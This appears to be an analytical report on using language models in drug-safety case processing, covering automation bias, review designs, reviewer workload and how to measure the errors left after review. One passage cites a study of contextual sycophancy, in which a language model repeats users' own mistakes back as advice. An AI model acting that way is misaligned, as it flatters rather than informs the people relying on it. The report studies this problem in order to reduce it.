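Sánchez reviews a trial in which fifty doctors worked through complex written cases, half of them with GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, so the doctors who used it gained very little from a model that outperformed them. The trial didn't measure why, but the doctors may have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or written poor prompts.

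The best account from drug safety concerns whole tools rather than single suggestions. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes how safety reviewers at the FDA accepted software for finding duplicate reports and rejected software for judging causality. These reviewers assess reports that companies have already processed and submitted.

Before the duplicate finder, reviewers searched for duplicates by hand in spreadsheets. The software grouped likely matches using many of the features reviewers already compared, and it displayed those features so they could see why it had grouped two reports. Reviewers could try it on their own work for six months. Most said they were likely or very likely to use it, and they had medium to high confidence in its output. One reviewer thought it had saved no time on a particular dataset but had found duplicates the reviewer would have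 missed. Several described it as a second check on their own search, not a replacement.

The causality software had a much harder task. One version ranked reports by how likely the drug was to have caused the event. This saved little work, because the reviewers still had to assess every report in the series. Another version sorted reports into those with enough information for a causality assessment and those without. The reviewers worried that it would misclassify an important report and they would never see it. They asked to see the components of the algorithm, not just its final answer. The algorithm relied on some features that the reviewers didn't use, and it couldn't draw on outside medical knowledge as they did.

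I doubt this was mostly algorithm aversion. Human assessors often disagree about causality, as noted earlier, so the reviewers had no settled answers to check the software against. Ball and colleagues themselves say it didn't perform well enough to be used without expert review. The reviewers' caution therefore looks sensible, and nobody measured how many correct classifications they rejected.

Ball and colleagues report what reviewers thought of the duplicate finder, but not how many wrong matches reviewers accepted. Reviewers liked the software partly because its proposed matches are fairly easy to verify. When it misses a duplicate, reviewers may still find it if they also do their own search. If they come to rely on the software and stop searching, they will be in the same position as the mammography readers whose tool missed a cancer.

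In case processing, reviewers who distrusted the machine too much would change entries that were right. Suppose a case has 69 entries, 67 of them right, and the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the right ones. That adds about 1.3 errors, which would cancel more than half the benefit of 2.4 genuine corrections. Wrong changes are probably rarer than this for simple fields. The pharmacists could reject a bottle with one click, whereas a case reviewer has to supply a different value and can usually see in the source that the original was right.

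### From pills and pictures to typed fields

The pharmacy trial is most relevant to fields with one clear answer in the source, such as the patient's age, the name of the medicine or the date of the email. Like the pharmacists in the trial, reviewers of these fields compare the machine's output with a reference and can tell in seconds whether it is right. The pharmacists overruled most wrong advice and looked longer when it conflicted with the pictures. Reviewers should be able to do the same if they look at the source.

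But the pharmacists had both pictures in front of them in every task. A case reviewer may have to open a document, find the right passage and work out which event a date refers to. Some will skip this when the entry looks plausible, so they won't see the kind of conflict that made the pharmacists look again. The finding that wrong advice prompts a closer look probably applies when the source is a short email displayed beside the form, but this is much less certain when it is a 40-page hospital record behind a link.

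People generally seem to defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to evidence cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The eye surgery records discussed earlier fit this pattern, since reviewers removed a larger share of the software's errors on basic items than on advanced ones. Checking extracted data against medical records is also closer to case processing than the tasks in any of the picture experiments.

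The mammogram ratings are a better comparison for MedDRA coding and some seriousness decisions, because these also require judgement. A reviewer who sees "skin discolouration" beside "went yellow" has to decide whether the term is good enough, much as a radiologist decides whether a suggested rating is close enough. Inexperienced reviewers will probably accept more of these errors than experienced ones. The 20% and 46% are not estimates of how often coders would choose the right term, because rating a mammogram on a scale is a different task from matching a written source to a dictionary term.

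The trial in Pakistan is the nearest match for the causality assessment and the narrative. Like them, it involved fluent text about a patient, where checking the conclusion takes much of the reasoning needed to reach it. Sánchez suggests that this overlap may be why AI helps doctors more when it marks a spot on an image than when it offers a diagnosis, although no trial has tested this explanation. A company should be especially wary of showing medical reviewers a proposed causality judgement before they have formed their own.

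Missing events worry me most. The mammography readers had the whole image in front of them and still found far fewer of the cancers that the tool had missed. A case reviewer who works from the form may not read the rest of the email at all. But anyone who does read the sentence about the mother's fall will understand that she hurt her wrist, whereas an expert can look straight at a faint cancer and not see it. Because of this difference, the size of the drop in mammography can't be applied to case review, but reviewers probably also find fewer of the events that the tool misses, particularly in long documents where the event takes up one line.

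None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when people review good software every day. The pharmacists' sessions had a median length of 59 minutes, and volunteers in a study know someone is watching their decisions. Case reviewers may work with the same software for years. They will learn its recurring mistakes, which should help them catch those, but they will also see it get thousands of ordinary fields right, which could make them check less carefully.

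## Ways to help reviewers catch machine errors

A company can ask reviewers to be more careful, or it can change what they see and what they must do before accepting an entry. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on online volunteers and doctors. Many of the changes take time. Pre-filling saved only about 20 minutes per case in the GPT-4 test, so extra checks that take longer than that would cancel the saving.

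### Prompts that force a pause

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others faced a "cognitive forcing function", a step meant to interrupt quick, habitual judgement. They had to either make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

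The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong.

| What participants saw | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion after a forcing step | 27% | 48% |

The forcing steps helped a lot, but people who had them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three versions didn't differ significantly in how much they helped, but they take different amounts of time. A 30-second wait on each of 69 fields would add about 35 minutes to a case, which is more than pre-filling saved. Using the wait on only three fields would add a minute and a half.

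Such prompts also appear to make people less accurate when the AI is right, which is another reason to use them sparingly. Across all the meals, people with a forcing step picked the right ingredient 57% of the time, and those who saw the suggestion immediately did so 56% of the time. If the forcing step made people 19 points better when the AI was wrong, it must have made them about five points worse when it was right, though this is a rough calculation from rounded averages. The balance would be worse in case processing, where perhaps 3.5% of entries are wrong instead of 25%. The loss is probably much smaller for typed fields such as the patient's age, since a reviewer can check them against the email.

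Reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to which prompt works. In the meal experiment, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. One prompt had people identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another had them consider what would happen if a step changed. The assumptions prompt reduced overreliance the most without adding to mental effort, but people rated the what-if prompt as more helpful. Using both in succession may be no better, or may be worse.

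A good prompt for a non-serious label might be "What must be true about hospital care for this label to be correct?" The label can be correct only if nobody was admitted, but the email indicates that someone was. A box that only asks "Are you sure?" doesn't give the reviewer anything specific to check.

### Entering the answer before seeing the machine's

With independent entry, the reviewer reads the source and fills in a field before the software shows its own answer. This should prevent anchoring.

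In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony and judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI gave the wrong assessment for the last defendant. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards.

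But the advantage mostly disappeared once the first group saw the wrong assessment too. When people had to confirm or change it, 43% of those who had already made their own judgement gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had the same result: 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others were right on all three cases where the AI was wrong.

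The screen may have contributed to this. In the last step, people confirmed or modified the AI's assessment, so the AI's answer was the default even for those who had just given their own. A case form could instead keep the reviewer's entry as the default and show the software's answer only where the two differ. That design is untested here, but it is close to Agudo and colleagues' recommendation that the human decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party settle disagreements. In interviews for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, participants likewise preferred AI that checks human work in the background to AI that demands constant attention.

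Independent entry also helps with omissions, provided the reviewer writes down every event in the source and doesn't just fill in a fixed number of boxes. The drawback is that someone has to read the source and type. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes two less laborious versions, in which people writing from a source document either read it or highlight the relevant parts before the AI's text appears. Highlighting would suit long hospital records, because a reviewer who has marked a line about a fall, for example, will notice if the form doesn't mention it.

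### Links to the source and reasons for accepting

A link from each entry to the exact passage it came from takes almost no effort to use, and easier checking should make reviewers less likely to defer to the machine.

Showing reviewers the source seems to work better than showing them the software's explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that explanations raised people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources encouraged them to accept right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants considered ChatGPT's explanations important for judging whether its answers were reliable, but they ended up agreeing with it in nine of the 13 instances where its first answer was wrong.

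Highlighting does not solve the problem either. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors and online workers making tutoring decisions with AI suggestions, which came alone or with highlighting, written reasoning or both. When the AI was wrong, people in every one of these conditions made more mistakes than people who had no AI. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. For the daughter's email, a link from "jaundice" to "went yellow" could make the form look well supported even though it omits the fall. Software could also mark the sentences it did not use for any field. In a short email, the sentence about the fall would then stand out, but in a 40-page hospital record most of the text would be marked.

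For high-risk fields, a company can also require reviewers to give a reason before accepting the machine's entry. Many systems require a reason only for changing it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes this imbalance in medicine, where a doctor who overrules an AI's cancer warning has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the AI is right. Beck and colleagues found that extra work discourages corrections, so requiring the same effort either way would remove that incentive to accept.

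Having reviewers select the passage that supports an entry would be better than asking for free-text reasons, which would probably turn into stock phrases such as "agree with AI" within a week. No single passage supports a non-serious label, because the label depends on the absence of every seriousness criterion. The reviewer could instead mark each criterion as not present in the source, which takes perhaps 20 seconds. Recording who made the decision may also help. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or accuracy.

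### A second model as a checker

A second model can process the same case and flag entries where its output differs from the first model's. This helps only where the two make different mistakes. If both wrongly code "went yellow" as skin discolouration, the entry isn't flagged.

Suppose again that the first model gets 100 of 1,000 terms wrong. Reviewers check only the terms the two models code differently, and they correct 80% of the errors they see. For simplicity, assume that when both models are wrong about a term, they choose the same wrong code.

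| Second model | Errors shared with the first | Terms flagged | Wrong terms corrected | Wrong terms left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 errors, unrelated to the first model's | 10 | 180 | 72 | 28 |
| 100 errors, mostly the same ones | 80 | 40 | 16 | 84 |
| 200 errors, unrelated to the first model's | 20 | 260 | 64 | 36 |

In the first row, the second model correctly codes 90 of the 100 terms that the first model got wrong, so it flags those 90. It also flags 90 terms that the first model coded correctly. In the second row, the checker is just as accurate but catches only 20 of the 100 errors. The third model makes twice as many errors as either of the others but is still a much better checker than the one in the second row, although it gives reviewers more flags to go through.

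The checker can even do harm if reviewers become less careful with terms it hasn't flagged. Say reviewers look at all 1,000 terms and normally catch 80 of the 100 errors, missing 20. The company then adds the checker from the second row, and reviewers still catch 16 of the 20 flagged errors but only 40 of the 80 unflagged ones. They now miss 44 errors.

A company has to measure how different the two models' errors are by running both on cases with independently settled answers and counting the mistakes they share. Two models from different developers may still fail together on a bad scan or an ambiguous phrase, particularly if both receive the same redacted text and instructions. A simple search of the original message for "hospital" or "kept her in" is much less capable than a language model, but it fails for different reasons. Human reviewers can also miss the same errors. *Check the box!*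 also cites a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. A second reviewer who opens the form that the first has approved isn't an independent check.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating from three checking models of different families. According to the abstract, these doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

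This result is promising, and a traffic light takes only a moment to read. But the doctors received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The researchers also planted the errors, so the checking models had no particular reason to make the same ones. They might well share a mistake that ChatGPT made by itself, so the benefit in ordinary use could be smaller.

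### Training, warnings and workload

Warning people about automation bias seems to help. In the crew simulation that *Check the box!* cites, participants who learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than other participants. More recently, in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who attended a workshop were about 16 percentage points less likely than others to accept suggested prompts for a language model, and they judged its answers more accurately.

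Warnings and training can change what people do, at least soon afterwards, but they don't seem to be enough by themselves. The doctors in the 2025 ChatGPT trial did worse with flawed advice despite their AI course. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines a related problem, in which a language model repeats the user's own mistakes back as advice. Training in AI literacy and prompting reduced direct copying of users' wrong answers but didn't stop their errors from spreading into the advice. A reviewer who asks a chatbot "This is non-serious, isn't it?" could have the same problem.

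Training is likely to work better when it is specific. CIOMS recommends teaching staff a system's known weaknesses and letting them practise on simulated false outputs. A reviewer can act on "check for phrases that imply an admission" more easily than on "beware of automation bias". CIOMS also warns that staff can overcorrect and dismiss an unexpected output that is right. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than education did.

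These measures will not help much if reviewers have no time to check. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists high workload among the conditions that make automation bias worse. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability* (2026), an analysis of AI-written clinical notes, argues that clinicians have a "finite verification budget" and that tools lose credibility when checking exceeds it. Case reviewers presumably have such a budget too. If a company uses all 20 saved minutes to raise the daily quota, reviewers will have no time for independent entry or forced pauses and will get through them as fast as the screen allows. The company could time the new checks before setting the quota, and limit the number of cases a person reviews in a day.

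### A different way to review the daughter's email

Seriousness, the suspect drug and the event terms are the most important fields to enter independently, because they affect the deadline and later searches for safety signals, and because missing events are hard to spot on a finished form.

The reviewer would first see only the email. She marks the case as serious because of the hospital stay, enters the arthritis tablets as the suspect drug, and lists jaundice, the fall and the wrist injury. The software then shows its answers where they differ from hers. If it has "skin discolouration" instead of jaundice and omits the fall, she rereads those two passages and changes her entries only if the email gives her reason to. If her answer on seriousness still differs from the software's, a colleague decides from the email, on a screen that doesn't show which answer came from the machine.

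People entering data by hand in the GPT-4 test took roughly 44 seconds per data point, so these five entries would take just under four minutes, leaving about 16 of the 20 minutes saved. Reading a long hospital record in full would take far longer.

The software can fill in most of the rest, including the mother's age and sex, the reporter's name, the start of treatment and the dates of the hospital stay. If each entry links to the passage it came from, a reviewer can check it in seconds. The date of receipt should come from the mail system, not from a language model's guess. The software can draft the narrative last, once the events are settled, so that the narrative includes the fall.

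A reviewer who works independently of the software will probably make different errors from it. Suppose the software misses 10% of events and reviewers who work from the form it filled in catch half of those, so 5% are lost. If an independent reviewer also misses 10%, and the two sets of misses are unrelated, only 1% are lost. But if the reviewer misses half of the events the software misses, the loss is 5% again. That could happen when events are hard for both to find, such as one mentioned in a single line on page 31 of a hospital record.

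A company that can't do this for every case might do it only for cases the software has labelled non-serious. But reviewers would soon work out what the hidden label was, so the company would have to mix in some cases labelled serious.

### How far to rely on human vigilance

Some critics doubt that people can ever do this job reliably. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that health systems rely too much on human vigilance, which is prone to error, to keep AI safe. Toro-Tobon and colleagues go further, saying that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (2026) argues that doctors who are formally responsible for notes written by software can't necessarily spot omissions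 and subtle changes of emphasis in them.

This criticism applies most strongly to the usual arrangement, in which a reviewer reads down a finished form looking for rare mistakes. Adler-Milstein and colleagues themselves suggest design strategies to make vigilance more effective, and the trials with forcing steps and traffic lights suggest that design can make a difference. Reading a short email and writing down what happened to the patient is also a much more natural task for a person than watching for errors in software that is nearly always right.

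In the meal experiment, however, people still did much worse when the AI was wrong than they did unaided, even with the improved designs. None of these trials involved drug safety staff, so a redesigned review might work better or worse on real cases. A company should test it before relying on it.

A basic test would randomly assign cases to the ordinary form or to independent entry and compare the results with answers that other people had decided separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of machine errors that reviewers catch, the company would need about 93 errors in each group. If the software makes three errors per case, 31 cases per group would be enough. If the company wants to study cases wrongly labeled as non-serious, and the software makes that error in one case in 200, it would need about 18,600 cases per group, so it would have to plant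 known errors instead.

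## How automation changes the reviewers' workload

Reviewers need time to enter key fields independently or to read a long hospital record to the end. Software frees up some time by doing the typing and writing first drafts of letters and narratives. If high-confidence cases skip review, reviewers also no longer handle many of their easiest cases.

People also have to check the software's entries, correct the wrong ones and handle exceptions, which are cases that the software can't finish or that fail an automatic check. They have to monitor error rates and repeat the formal testing when the model changes. Other staff do much of this work, so timing only the reviewers undercounts it. Lysiuk, head of pharmacovigilance at a software company, says in the trade article *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that most vendors' timelines left out the testing, monitoring and change control that regulated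 work requires. PPD, a contract research company, says in *How AI Is Moving From Promise to Practice in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) that automation can be inefficient when partners send reports in different formats and the software has to be configured for each one. CIOMS warns that a poor system can create more manual work than it saves if people need a long time to understand and verify its output.

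### Time per case

A simple model of the reviewer's share of the work is:

time per case = checking time + number of corrections × time per correction

The software saves the reviewer time if checking a case, including reading the source, takes less time than entering it by hand.

The GPT-4 test results imply that a case took about 51 minutes by hand and 31 minutes with pre-filled fields, including time for an average of 2.4 corrections. If we assume each correction took two minutes, corrections took about 5 minutes and checking took the other 26, or about 23 seconds for each of the 69 entries. The table shows how the total would change under different conditions.

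| Situation | Checking (minutes) | Correcting (minutes) | Total | Saved compared with 51 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the test | 26 | 5 | 31 | 20 |
| Software makes no errors, people still check everything | 26 | 0 | 26 | 25 |
| Software needs 12 corrections per case | 26 | 24 | 50 | 1 |
| Same software as in the test, people check half the entries | 13 | 2 | about 16 | about 35 |

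Perfect software would save only five more minutes, because the reviewer would still have to check everything. Checking only half the entries would save about 15 more minutes. A company that has good software and wants to save more time will therefore be tempted to have reviewers check fewer entries, but in the last row of the table, reviewers also correct only half as many errors.

In *How LLMs Can Advance Safety Case Intake*, Roemming, Hauben and colleagues (2025) estimated a time saving of 39%, based partly on their own test and partly on published literature. The estimate covers data extraction and the initial case report, so it doesn't mean that a whole case, including the medical assessment, takes 39% less time.

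The model also leaves out work that doesn't depend on the number of cases. Suppose a company spends 200 hours a year on monitoring and 150 hours on retesting after each of two model updates, a total of 500 hours. With 10,000 cases a year, saving 20 minutes on each frees 3,333 hours, so the net saving is 2,833 hours, or 17 minutes per case. With 2,000 cases, it frees 667 hours, and the net saving is only 167 hours, or five minutes per case.

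### Follow-up letters at Bayer

The best measurement from everyday case processing is for a smaller task, writing follow-up letters like the one that would ask the daughter about blood results and other medicines. *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* (Benaïche, Billaut-Laden and colleagues, 2025) reports how long this work took at the French branch of the drugmaker Bayer in early 2024.

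MyGenAssist, Bayer's internal version of ChatGPT, put case details into one of two approved letter templates and translated the questions from English into French. A pharmacovigilance officer then reviewed the letter and changed it if necessary. The measured time ran from when the officer acknowledged the case until the letter had been sent and the database updated, so it included checking and correcting the letter.

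Three officers handled 48 cases without the tool over nine weeks, then 74 with it over the next nine. The average time per case fell from 22.25 to 16.97 minutes. After adjusting for the officer, the type of recipient and the number of questions, Benaïche and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the time by 23.3% (95% confidence interval 13.8% to 32.8%). Staff needed only two hours of training.

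The time saving is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Benaïche and colleagues call their study a crossover, yet every officer worked without the tool first. One was a newcomer, who would probably have become faster anyway. The officers also handled about 50% more cases in the second period, so they may have worked faster because they were busier. The researchers had no measure of case complexity. They consider a difference of more than five minutes too large for such unmeasured factors to cast doubt on it, which seems too confident for a before-and-after comparison.

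Benaïche and colleagues also conclude that the tool didn't change how often people replied. People replied in 20 of 48 cases (42%) without it and 27 of 74 (36%) with it. These numbers are compatible with anything from a drop of about 23 percentage points to a rise of about 13. Among physicians, the reply rate fell from 48% to 33%, though this could also be due to chance. A real drop would add to the workload, because French rules require a second attempt when the first gets no answer. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the drafts, so it's unclear from the study how much of the remaining 17 minutes was spent correcting them.

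The range of times narrowed from 9–38 minutes to 10–25. Long cases seemed to save the most time, and the easiest saved little or none. For the French team's caseloads from 2021 to 2023, the tool would have saved 66 to 109 hours a year. Spending 150 hours retesting it after a model update would take more time than it saved in a year, although a letter that an officer always reads may need lighter testing.

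### Larger savings in company accounts

GSK staff report a much larger figure for literature screening, in which companies search published articles for reportable side effects. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues gave a commercial language model 89 articles that a specialist had already assessed. In 30 minutes, the model checked them for adverse events, pregnancy information and possible safety signals, and summarised each one. GSK estimated that manual review would have taken 890 minutes, and called the difference a "theoretical" reduction of about 97%.

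This figure compares machine time with human time and leaves out the time reviewers would spend checking the answers. If a reviewer took four minutes to check each article instead of ten to assess it, human time would fall by 60%. The model correctly identified all 25 abstracts that contained an adverse event, but with so few abstracts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 11%. It also made errors in five of the 89 full-text summaries because it had trouble extracting text from complex tables. The test is a good reason to try the model in live screening, but it doesn't establish how much work reviewers would save.

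A large time saving also came with little checking in another field, the curation of breast cancer records. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* reports that physicians spent about 1,025 hours on 1,336 cases by hand and about 96 hours on a different 1,734 cases with a language model. The 96 hours include two days of validation by two physicians. Even if both spent eight hours a day on it, validation averaged only about one minute per case.

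| Source | Task | Human work after the software | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIOMS | Filling in case fields | People checked every field | 39% (estimate) |
| Benaïche and colleagues | Follow-up letters | An officer reviewed every letter | 23% |
| *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* | Extracting cancer data | About a minute of validation per case at most | 91% |
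| Glaser and colleagues | Literature screening | Not counted | 97% ("theoretical") |

The tasks differ, but the pattern fits the time-per-case model, since savings are largest where people do little checking or the time spent checking isn't counted. For planning a process with full human review, a saving of 20% to 40% is a more realistic starting point than 90%.

Software vendors' public figures are harder to use. ArisGlobal's *Safety Case Intake Revolutionized*, a product page, advertises "up to 65% increased intake efficiency". This could mean 65% more cases per hour, which would cut the time per case by 39%, the same as in the GPT-4 test, or it could mean 65% less time per case, a much stronger claim. ArisGlobal's *Another Top Global Pharmaceutical Organization Goes Live with LifeSphere NavaX* (December 2025) announced that a large drug company was using the software live for data extraction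 and narrative drafting. Going live shows that the company was willing to adopt the software, but it doesn't show how long reviewers now spend on a case.

IQVIA's *Building trust through governance part 2* (2025) reports 97% accuracy over more than 500,000 data points in 2,753 records. This is also a company figure, and it measures accuracy rather than time. Records average about 180 data points, so a 3% error rate means five or six errors per record. If each correction takes two minutes, fixing them would take about 11 minutes per record, plus the time needed to find them.

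Independent evidence is scarce. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, counts only six studies in its group on documentation support, guardrails and similar infrastructure. Some companies also automated for reasons other than saving time. According to PPD, the volume of reports during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout forced companies to automate because they didn't have enough case processors. Without automation, these companies would realistically have had a growing backlog rather than careful manual processing.

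### When the easy cases leave the queue

If software handles the easy cases by itself, total work falls but the average remaining case takes longer. Timings from a Swiss hospital project that didn't use AI show how large this effect can be. *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* reports that staff searching hospital records for drug reactions to report averaged 2.2 minutes on each of the 614 cases they excluded and 9.4 minutes on each of the first 80 they confirmed. The average across both groups was 3.0 minutes, so removing the excluded cases would have raised it to 9.4.

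If software had removed all 614 excluded cases, the number of cases would have fallen by 88%, but the review time by only 64%. The average time per remaining case would have tripled to 9.4 minutes. Cutting staff time by 88% would therefore have left reviewers with about a third of the time they needed.

The same thing can happen with a daily target in drug safety. Suppose a team receives 1,000 cases a week, of which 700 are easy and take 20 minutes each to review, and 300 are hard and take 60 minutes each. The average is 32 minutes, so a target of 15 cases in an eight-hour day is reasonable. The company then exempts 600 of the easy cases from review.

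| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy cases for review | 700 | 100 |
| Hard cases for review | 300 | 300 |
| Average time needed | 32 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Realistic daily target | 15 | 9 or 10 |

If the target stays at 15, reviewers have 32 minutes for each case but need 50, so they can do about 64% of the checking. Suppose they would catch 80% of the errors with enough time, and the errors are evenly spread through the material. They would then catch 0.64 × 80%, or about 51%, of the errors. With five machine errors in each of the 400 cases, about 980 errors would remain, compared with 400 if reviewers had enough time.

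Good reviewers would lose less than this if they checked the most important fields first. But they could miss more of the events that aren't on the form than the average suggests, because they can easily skip reading the source to find those events when time is short.

A fixed target also penalises people for finding mistakes. A reviewer who corrects eight errors at two minutes each has 16 of the 32 minutes left for checking, while a colleague who notices only two has 28 and will find the target easier to meet. A company can avoid this by setting separate targets for easy and hard cases, re-timing both kinds of case whenever it changes the routing threshold, and not counting correction time against the reviewer.

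Lysiuk points out that people doing the work manually also make mistakes when they are tired, for example on their hundredth case of the week. Automation could reduce such mistakes if reviewers get fewer cases and enough time for each, but not if they get the same number of cases with all the easy ones removed.

### Harder work with less practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem, mainly in industrial plants where machines ran the process and people took over when something went wrong. Designers automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left the rest to operators. This took away the easy parts of the job and could make the difficult parts harder.

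The operator therefore needed more skill than before but had less chance to practise. Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop it by acting and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. Early automated plants worked partly because their operators had once run them by hand. The plants were "riding on their skills", she wrote, and later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have them. A supervisor called in to help could be out of practice too.

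An experienced coder may have seen hundreds of phrases like "went yellow" and learned which ones suggest jaundice. Someone hired after automation would see mostly the phrases that were difficult for the software, often with a suggested code already in the field, and would have less experience to help them recognise a wrong code. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives some reason for concern, since inexperienced radiologists did much worse than very experienced ones when the suggested rating was wrong.

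Parts of Bainbridge's argument don't apply to case review. A plant operator may have to act within seconds, whereas a case reviewer has time to look up a term or ask a colleague. Reviewers also keep reading about patients, so they won't lose every skill at the same rate. Her paper doesn't estimate how quickly coding or medical judgement would fade. Still, her claim that automation leaves people less able to do the work themselves seems right, especially for staff who never learned to process a case by hand.

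Bainbridge also cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. Independent entry would also add to reviewers' workload if they did it for all 69 fields.

### Who gets the better jobs

CIOMS is more optimistic and expects staff to spend less time on repetitive work and more on scientifically complex questions. It also expects some staff to test and monitor AI systems, investigate inconsistent assessments or work with vendors. Wu and colleagues likewise expect human expertise to become more strategic and more focused on oversight.

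This could be true for some staff and Bainbridge's account for others. A physician who no longer has to write every narrative can spend longer on whether a drug caused a patient's jaundice. A data entry specialist who now approves pre-filled fields all day has a more monotonous job and fewer chances to learn. Retraining could move that person into better work, but the company has to fund it and allow time for it. Benaïche and colleagues say that Bayer's team could spend the hours it saved on more valuable activities, but they didn't track whether it did.

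CIOMS warns that automation may make some roles obsolete and leave a smaller, less diverse and less experienced workforce, as companies have seen when they moved work offshore. It also says that changing AI performance makes staffing needs hard to forecast. After routing, the team with 1,000 cases a week needs about 333 hours of review a week, or eight or nine people working 40 hours each. If the model starts to miss serious cases and the company restores full review, the team will need another 200 hours a week, or five more people. If those people have left, the company can't restore review quickly, and new recruits may be least able to spot the errors that caused the problem.

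Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. A drug company could have each reviewer process two cases a week from a blank form. At the speeds in the GPT-4 test, this would add about 40 minutes to each person's week, less than 2% of a 40-hour week. New staff could start with easy cases that would otherwise skip review, and a colleague could go through their mistakes with them before they began checking the software's work.

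## Measuring the errors that remain after review

A company can easily count how many entries its reviewers edit and how many finished cases pass quality control (QC). Neither figure measures how many errors people missed, and both can improve while review gets worse.

Suppose software gets 5% of 10,000 cases wrong, with one error in each flawed case, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The company then switches to a better model that gets only 1% wrong. Reviewers now rarely encounter an error, and they catch only half of them.

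| | Old model | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases the software gets wrong | 500 | 100 |
| Cases reviewers correct | 400 | 50 |
| Flawed cases left | 100 | 50 |

Reviewers now miss 50 flawed cases, half as many as before, but they would miss only 20 if they still caught 80%. A manager couldn't tell from the edit count that review had got worse, because a fall from 400 edits to 50 looks like the improvement expected from an upgrade. If the manager still assumed 80% detection, they would estimate from the 50 edits that only 12 or 13 flawed cases were left.

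The QC pass rate has a similar weakness:

error rate recorded in QC = residual error × share of those errors that QC staff catch

If 50 of 10,000 approved cases are flawed, the true error rate is 0.5%. If QC staff start from the approved form and catch 40% of the flawed cases, they will record an error rate of 0.2% and a pass rate of 99.8%. If they stop reading the source altogether, the pass rate will be close to 100%.

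A checker's accuracy rate can also be misleading. *Technicians checking technicians*, an article on hospital pharmacies, describes a 1995–96 study in which pharmacists and technicians both checked 10,608 syringes. The pharmacists were 99.86% accurate and the technicians 99.83%. But so few syringes had errors that someone who approved every one without looking would have been about 99% accurate. Between them, the two groups found 100 errors. The pharmacists missed 14 of these and the technicians 17, so they caught at most 86% and 83% of all errors.

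Technicians in the programme that followed had to maintain at least 99.75% accuracy in monthly audits. A technician who approved every syringe would have failed at the error rate in the study, but would pass if only one syringe in 500 were faulty, because their accuracy would be 99.8%.

### Processing a sample again from the source

Reviewers who process two cases a week from a blank form to stay in practice could also provide one of the best measurements of the errors that remain after review. The company would give them randomly chosen cases that have already gone through the ordinary process and that they haven't seen. They would work from the original email and documents, without the machine's values or the finished record. Nine reviewers would cover more than 900 cases a year.

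Someone then has to compare the new record with the old one and settle the differences, without knowing which record each value came from. This step is essential because the person reprocessing the case also makes mistakes. If 2% of entries are wrong in the old record and 3% are wrong in the new one, the two will disagree on about 5% of entries, and most of those disagreements will come from errors in the new record.

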